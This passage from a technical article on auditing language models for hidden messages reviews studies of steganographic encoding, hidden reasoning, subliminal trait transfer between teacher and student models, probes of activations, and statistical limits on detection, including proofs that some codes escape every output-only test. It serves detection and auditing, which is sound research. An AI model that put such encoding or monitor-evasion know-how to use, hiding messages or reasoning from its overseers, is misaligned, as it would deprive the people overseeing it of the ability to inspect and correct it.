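A decoder can also return the original message when the text no longer contains it. Tailor and colleagues took answers from which Gemini had recovered the message and edited them so that the hidden message differed by one character. They confirmed each change with the verifier and gave Gemini the same instructions as before. In 58 trials, Gemini returned the original message 44 times, the edited message 4 times and something else 10 times. Scoring against the original message would count those 44 trials as successful recoveries.

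Two controls show that Gemini was still using the text. When the edits changed the wording but kept the hidden message, Gemini returned that message in 59 of 60 trials. When the edits replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49. It couldn't have guessed the messages from the topic of the answer, because the researchers chose topics and messages independently.

Spelling correction probably explains many of the 44. When an edit changed "media molds us" to "meeia molds us", Gemini returned the original phrase. When an edit changed "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", which is also plausible English, Gemini returned the edited version. But it also returned "tolar is clean" uncorrected, so spelling correction can't be the whole explanation.

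Recovering the right phrase therefore shows that the decoder got enough from the text to identify it, but the decoder may not have read every letter there. Two of the six rules in the original experiment specify exactly where each letter of the message must go. Under those rules, the decoders recovered 294 messages from answers with letters missing or misplaced. Some of the 946 unexplained recoveries may have happened the same way.

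The choice of messages makes such repairs easier. Twelve random letters contain about 56 bits, but the researchers drew their phrases from a list with only 412 distinct entries, so each message contained at most log₂ 412 ≈ 8.7 bits. The decoders didn't have the list, but they could use English to make repairs. An auditor can avoid this problem by planting random strings, whose spelling a decoder can't correct. The auditor can then use Fano's inequality to convert the rate of exact recovery into a number of bits.

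### What models can hide when asked

The list of phrases came from *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), an earlier study by Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. According to Tailor and colleagues, it measured whether models given different kinds of help could pass encoded messages or reason in encoded text, and whether a monitor noticed. It counted a message as failed if the decoder couldn't rebuild it, so a failure doesn't show whether the encoder or the decoder was at fault.

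*NEST* tested hidden reasoning in 34 models, from older ones to the frontier models of the time. Each model had to work out the answer to one question while writing ordinary text about another. The paper measured how often the model refused, evaded a monitor and got the hidden question right, and how accurately it encoded its reasoning. It compared accuracy on the hidden question with three baselines: reasoning openly, answering immediately, and writing meaningless filler before answering.

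Attempts at hidden reasoning did worse than filler in every combination tested. Filler, like the counting in Roger's test, contains no reasoning, so the attempts were not helping.

The models did much better when they were given the message to hide than when they also had to work it out. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly encoded every sequence of eight single-digit numbers. With four-digit numbers, it got 92% of individual numbers right but only 54% of complete sequences. The main obstacle was therefore having to work out the message while hiding it, not a lack of space in the text. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 explicitly refused the instruction but still produced a partly valid encoding, so an auditor should check the text even after a refusal.

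These results may not apply to current models, since newer ones have replaced both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *NEST* also relied on prompts alone, and a model trained to hide its reasoning might hide it better.

### A student model as the decoder

In subliminal learning, the planted content is a trait instead of a message. The trait is the source, the teacher model is the encoder, and the student is the decoder. A student trained on a teacher's number sequences can pick up the teacher's preference for an animal. Researchers discard any teacher reply that contains anything but numbers, and they compare the student with a control copy trained on numbers from the model without the trait. If the student names the animal more often than the control does, the numbers must have carried information about the trait, even though inspection reveals no reference to the animal.

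Students can pick up skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. A control student, whose training differed only in that the original model had written the answers, scored 26.6%.

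#### Why a shared starting model helps

Suppose the teacher and student both start from parameters θ₀, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the effect of each parameter on each output. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

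Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about. If the student has different starting parameters, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) turned this argument into a test that an auditor can run before training. In a small image classifier, the match between the first step and the teacher's direction predicted almost perfectly how much the student would learn. The test didn't work reliably for traits in language models.

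The teacher and student also don't strictly need to share a starting model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teachers to favour an animal and measured how much more probable the animal's name became for students than for controls. The table shows their results for small Pythia models that learned from number sequences. The last column covers only students that beat every control.

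| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the last row shows more transfer than chance would produce, but the typical gain is tiny. An auditor using a student as a detector should therefore start it from the same model as the suspected teacher, if that model is available.

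Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any dependence on the prompt or on earlier numbers. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while students from another model family, OLMo, acquired only 5% to 36%. An auditor could detect a shift in frequencies by counting, but wouldn't learn from the counts which animal the shift stood for.

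### Traits that the student doesn't show

A student can miss a trait that is in the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the teacher's instruction from its number sequences directly. If s is a candidate instruction, the original model's average loss on the data when it follows s is

L(s) = H + D(s)

Here H is the unavoidable loss from the teacher's randomness, and D(s) is the divergence between the probabilities under the true instruction and those under s. D(s) is never negative and is zero for the true instruction, so with enough unfiltered data no other instruction can fit better.

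Trying every possible text is impossible, so the method first replaces the instruction with adjustable vectors and tunes them to make the data as probable as possible. It then has the model put the vectors into words and builds an instruction sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that fit the data best. The resulting instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven search methods that did not put vectors into words never named it.

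The method worked equally well on data from Llama models whose students had hardly changed, so the numbers carried the trait even though ordinary finetuning barely transferred it. When Hu and colleagues changed how the students trained, for instance by adding 16 random tokens to their instructions, the Llama students showed the preference too. But the recovered instructions aren't fully reliable. One correctly described a tendency to flatter people but also included irrelevant remarks about carbohydrates.

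An auditor may miss a trait that a student model has picked up if the test prompts don't trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number sequences and the teacher's probabilities for them, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such names and never on the others. An auditor who used only men's names would therefore have missed the trait.

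A student's answers can also indicate a trait that is only related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on a teacher's number sequences often became more likely to name the teacher's trait or a similar one. These answers are therefore better evidence that the data carry some hidden influence than of exactly what that influence is.

Examining the student's weights may help. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students as the text-reading part of an image generator. They could identify nearly every student's trait from its weights, including traits that didn't appear in the images. But Madl found that a tendency to agree with false claims passed to students at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, even though the training had excluded words that signal agreement or correction. None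 of the four audits tried detected the tendency.

Sometimes the teacher produces no text to inspect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, which the teacher scored, and it still acquired the teacher's hidden trait.

### Reading the text or the activations

A detector that reads only the text is the easiest to use, but its performance varies greatly. Tailor and colleagues measured it by AUC, which is how often an answer with a hidden message got a higher suspicion score than an ordinary answer. For Gemini's answers under one rule, the AUC was 0.98 for one unexpected pattern and 0.72 for another, although the two groups of answers involved different tasks.

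In a larger set of tests, the AUC was below 0.5 for 8 of 48 combinations of model and rule, and as low as 0.22. In those cases, the detector usually scored answers with hidden messages as less suspicious than ordinary ones, possibly because the instructions had told the encoder to look normal. An auditor who had planted the messages could discover this and reverse the ranking, but the same scores would be misleading in ordinary use.

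Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, compared tests of a model's output with probes of its activations. They finetuned Llama and Ministral models to encode a four-letter secret from the prompt in the wording of their answers. A common test checks whether a model's token probabilities differ from the original model's, but any finetuning changes them.

Westphal and colleagues also argue that a large hidden message can require little change to the model's token probabilities. In their example, each token carries 10 hidden bits with a divergence of only 0.026 nats. The example assumes that the token needed is always the original model's second choice, with a probability of 0.3. But 10 bits require 1,024 equally likely symbols, each with its own tokens, and the second choice can represent only one of them.

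The text itself would also look strange. The likeliest tokens for the 1,024 symbols have a combined probability of at most 1 under the original model, so encoding each token takes an average of at least

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

compared with the 3 bits assumed earlier for ordinary text. An auditor with the original model should notice this easily. In the experiments, however, each token carried only one hidden bit. The minimum is then 1 bit per token, and the text could pass as ordinary.

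Linear probes gave a clearer signal. The researchers trained probes on the hidden states from 800 answers and tested them on another 200. At the last layer, the probes predicted the hidden bits with 95% to 100% accuracy for most of the finetuned models and about 60% for the original models, compared with 50% for random guessing. The original models probably scored above chance because the secret was in the prompt, and hidden states carry information about the prompt whether or not the model is hiding anything. So only the gap in accuracy between the finetuned and original models suggests a code.

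These probes required the auditor to know the code, and an auditor who knows it could decode the text directly. The last hidden state also has to contain a bit if the model uses that state to choose a token that encodes the bit. A second kind of probe is more useful because it predicts a numerical representation of the secret and doesn't require the auditor to know the code. It also did better on finetuned models than on the originals, although the difference was smaller and less clear for Ministral when the researchers trained all of its weights.

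As a control, the researchers scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The first kind of probe then detected the finetuning in only three of eight cases. The second kind still gave higher scores for the finetuned models, except for the fully finetuned Ministral. Activations can therefore reveal this kind of training even when the secret can't be recovered from the text.

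An auditor using either probe needs the model's hidden states, the original model for comparison and planted secrets to train it on. Someone who can only read the model's answers lacks the first two, and Westphal and colleagues describe detection from outputs alone as an open problem. They also warn that future training methods might produce models that evade linear probes.

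## What a negative result can establish

After newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in images on auction sites, Provos and Honeyman (*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, 2001) examined more than two million images linked to eBay auctions and found no hidden messages.

Their detector looked for traces of three programs that hide messages in JPEG images. A JPEG file stores a picture as a list of whole numbers, and these programs write the message into the last binary digit of some of them. In an ordinary picture, 2 might be more common than 3. An encrypted message contains 0s and 1s about equally often, so hiding one makes the counts more even within pairs that differ only in that digit, and the detector measured how even they were. It flagged about 17,000 images. About 15,000 of these seemed to come from one of the programs, JPHide, and the researchers tried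 to open them by guessing passwords from a dictionary. They had mixed in some images with known messages to check that the search was working, and it opened only those messages.

Provos and Honeyman give three possible explanations: hardly anyone was hiding messages on the internet, people were using programs that the detector couldn't recognise, or everyone had chosen a strong password. They favour the first, because an earlier study had found nearly 25% of passwords easy to guess and some people would probably have used a detectable program. This reasoning is persuasive for a large number of unconnected users, but much less so for one careful group that always uses the same program and strong passwords, the kind of group the newspapers were worried about.

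### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen summaries from the complaint assistant and the test flags none. Let d be the share of all the assistant's summaries that the test would flag. Then d is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the 300 planted secrets.

This limits the rate of detections, but the auditor wants to know the rate of hidden messages. Let p be the share of summaries that contain a message, and let s be the test's sensitivity, the share of those messages that it catches. If the test never gives a false alarm, then d = s × p, so

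p ≤ 0.01 / s

If a test that catches only 20% of messages finds none, up to 5% of summaries could still contain one. The table gives this limit for other sensitivities and for a larger sample.

| Sensitivity | Limit after 300 clean outputs | Limit after 3,000 clean outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 0% | none | none |

Testing more outputs can make up for low sensitivity, but not for a sensitivity of zero. The sensitivity is also an estimate. If the 20% comes from catching 40 of 200 planted messages, the true figure could be as low as 15%. Allowing for this uncertainty as well as the sampling error from testing 300 outputs raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

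The same reasoning makes the eBay result quite strong for JPHide. In trials on known cases, the detector missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide messages. If it caught only 40%, and the dictionary contained a quarter of the passwords, the whole search would have found about 10% of messages. With 30 JPHide messages among the two million images, the chance of finding none would have been 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%. But the newest version of OutGuess, another program, preserved the statistics that the detector measured, so the search could not detect its messages and sets no upper limit on its use.

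### When most alarms are false

If only 1 summary in 1,000 contained a message, most alarms from the detector in the previous section would be false. The same would be true of a more accurate test that catches 90% of messages and flags 1% of ordinary summaries. Out of 100,000 summaries, that test would raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be true. Provos and Honeyman think most of their 17,000 flagged images were false alarms for the same reason.

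A clean result from this test is more informative. About 10 of the 98,911 summaries it doesn't flag, or 1 in 10,000, contain messages, so a summary that passes is ten times less likely to contain one than an untested summary. With the 20% test from the previous example, a summary that passes would be only a fifth less likely to contain one.

Running a second test on the flagged outputs can filter out false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes were independent, 81 messages and about 10 ordinary summaries would still be flagged, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be true. The improvement is smaller when the tests make the same mistakes, as tests that measure similar features tend to do.

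### Messages that match ordinary outputs

A test can have low sensitivity because it is badly designed, or because there is almost nothing for it to find. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured how well a method hides messages by how little it changes the distribution of outputs. Let P₀(z) be the probability of output z in ordinary use, and P₁(z) its probability when the outputs carry messages. The method is ε-secure if

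D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(z) ln [ P₀(z) / P₁(z) ] ≤ ε

This is the KL divergence, measured in nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the method is perfectly secure.

Suppose the complaint assistant normally writes "begin" 70% of the time and "start" 30%. If it uses that choice to send encrypted bits, each word appears half the time, and the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08 nats per choice. An auditor who counts the words in enough summaries will notice the change, just as the eBay detector flagged pairs of numbers that were too even. But if the assistant normally uses each word half the time, sending encrypted bits leaves the distribution unchanged.

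An output-only test is a rule that decides, for each possible output, whether to raise an alarm. If the two distributions are identical, any such rule raises alarms equally often in both cases. If they are merely close, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the rates can differ:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(ε/2)

For ε = 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. A test with no false alarms can catch at most 1 − e^(−ε) of messages, or about 2%. As the table shows, 300 clean results from such a test would be consistent with messages in half of the outputs.

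These limits apply to whatever the auditor tests as a unit. The divergences of independent outputs add up, so 300 altered summaries at 0.02 nats each total 6 nats, and the inequality no longer rules out a reliable test of the whole collection. Pooling helps here, as it does in membership inference, unless security is perfect. In that case each summary's divergence is zero, so the total is zero however many the auditor collects.

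#### A warden with limited computing power

Cachin's definition allows for any test, including ones that would take longer than the age of the universe. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, considered only tests that someone could actually run. They define security through a game:

1. The warden draws as many ordinary outputs as they like.
2. The warden submits messages of their own choosing to a second source. This source either hides those messages in its outputs or ignores them and returns ordinary outputs.
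3. The warden guesses which kind of source it is.

The warden's advantage is the difference between how often they guess "hidden" when the source is hiding messages and how often they do so when it isn't. A method is secure if this advantage is tiny for every warden within given limits on computing time and the number and length of requests. The distributions of outputs with and without hidden messages may be quite different, as long as no feasible calculation reveals the difference.

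Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods of hiding messages exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern encryption also depends on these functions, so if it is secure, some hidden messages can escape every practical output-only test. Collecting more ordinary outputs for comparison won't help, since the warden in the game already has an unlimited supply.

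#### What the result needs

The sender and receiver must share a key that the warden doesn't have. The outputs must also be unpredictable enough to leave room for a message. In the proof, every possible next block of output must have a probability below one half, whatever came before it. A model that always writes its most likely token doesn't meet this condition.

The sender must also be able to draw repeated, independent samples of how an ordinary output would continue. Hopper and colleagues call this requirement the weakest point of all their constructions, because a person may be unable to meet it and a real warden would exploit that. A program that can rerun a language model from the same point could easily draw these samples, but it is less clear that a model could do so on its own while writing a single answer.

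The theorem also shows only that secure methods exist, not that any particular model has learned one. A code that arises in training may be as crude as the one that evened out "begin" and "start". An auditor who finds nothing can't tell from the outputs whether they contain no message or a very well hidden one.

### Going beyond the outputs

An auditor who can watch a receiver act on the output has evidence that neither definition considers. The steganographic gap is based on this idea, and Anwar and colleagues show how it relates to Cachin's definition. Suppose the receiver and an auditor who sees only the outputs must each decide whether an output contains a message. If half of the outputs do and the receiver is always right, the normalised gap is 1 minus the largest difference between detection and false-alarm rates that any output-only test could achieve. For a perfectly secure method,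 that difference is zero, so the gap is 1, its maximum.

The size of the gap depends on how much the message helps the receiver and has little to do with its length, so a single bit can produce a large gap if it settles a decision, and a long message that nobody needs produces none. Anwar and colleagues prove that a zero gap on a list of questions means the message would not help the receiver answer any of them, provided that the message is securely encrypted and the two readers are equally able apart from the key.

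Inspecting the model can also help, as with the probes Westphal and colleagues trained on planted secrets. But how much a clean result shows depends on the probe's sensitivity, just as it does for a text detector.

A negative result can establish more if the tester controls the model's randomness. For example, if the assistant that scrambles the employee number with a one-time key K gets K from random numbers that the company controls, the company can keep those numbers fixed, change only the employee number in the prompt, and see whether the synonyms change. Almost any edit to a prompt may shift a few words, so the company should also try changing a number that doesn't matter, such as the page count of the complaint.

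Someone who controls the randomness can also remove messages without detecting them. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who could replace every output with a fresh draw from the ordinary distribution would destroy anything hidden there. Wartime censors used a cruder method, deleting innocent-looking sentences at random. A company can get some of this protection by drawing the random numbers itself after the model has calculated its probabilities, which prevents the model from using the draw to send a message. The model could still send one through the probabilities, by making "begin" almost certain for a 0 and "start" almost certain for a 1. Light editing gives weaker protection. Hopper and colleagues proved that messages can survive a warden who may change only a limited part of each output.

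*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on the computation itself to detect a related threat, the theft of a model's weights.

### Finding ordinary reasoning to compare with

Both definitions assume that the distribution of "ordinary" outputs is known, or at least that the warden can sample from it. Anwar and colleagues argue that this assumption is circular for a model's chain of thought, because an auditor would have to know which reasoning contains a code before they could collect reasoning that contains none.

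If the auditor uses reasoning from the suspect model as the baseline, any code that model uses regularly will count as normal. If the baseline comes from an earlier version or a different model, the test may flag harmless changes, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. Training can also produce odd wording that hides nothing. The test may still miss a code that looks entirely normal.

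The eBay search shows how much a poor match can matter. The detector gave no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from a digital camera. By the calculation above, its false-alarm rate on photographs from that camera was at most about 0.2%. It flagged roughly 1% of images from the web, nearly all of them probably false alarms. Provos and Honeyman blame the low quality of many web images, and also found that drawings and plain backgrounds could trigger the detector.

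Anwar and colleagues nevertheless accept that statistical tests that take little compute could be useful as a first screen, with a more careful test for the cases that need it. This seems right, since the eBay detector was inaccurate but still reduced two million images to a set small enough for the researchers to try to open. However, nobody looks again at what the screen passes. If the screen flags 20% of hidden messages and the careful test confirms 90% of those, the two together find only 18%. Also running the careful test on a random sample of unflagged outputs would show some of what the screen misses.

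### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

To put a number on s, the auditor needs outputs that are known to contain messages:

1. Choose several codes and have a model hide messages in outputs like the ones under audit, with the same tasks and similar lengths.
2. Confirm that each message is really there, so that an encoding failure doesn't count as a miss.
3. Fix the test's threshold, then mix the planted outputs with ordinary ones and run the test without revealing which is which.
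4. Report the share of messages caught separately for each code and message length.

The last step matters because sensitivity varies widely between codes. In Provos and Honeyman's trials, the detector caught about 98% of messages from a program called JSteg, 40% from an older version of OutGuess, and none from the newest version. An auditor who had planted only JSteg messages would have reported a sensitivity of about 98% and missed every message from the newest OutGuess. Short messages were also harder to detect than long ones. When a test finds nothing, the lowest sensitivity among the planted codes is a safer figure to use than the average, but an unknown code could be harder to detect than any of them.

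Checking for known codes with a fixed program has the same limitation. Tailor and colleagues stress that a check that finds nothing doesn't show that no message was there.

An average catch rate also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. Suppose a test catches 20% of planted messages across five codes. If it has a 20% chance of catching each message, whatever the code, then 300 clean outputs limit messages to about 5% of outputs, and 3,000 limit them to 0.5%. But it might instead catch every message in one code and none in the other four. If the assistant always uses the same code, as a single trained model well might, the 300 outputs are effectively one trial. If all five codes were equally likely beforehand, a clean result reduces the odds that the assistant is using one of them by only a fifth, and testing more outputs won't reduce them further.
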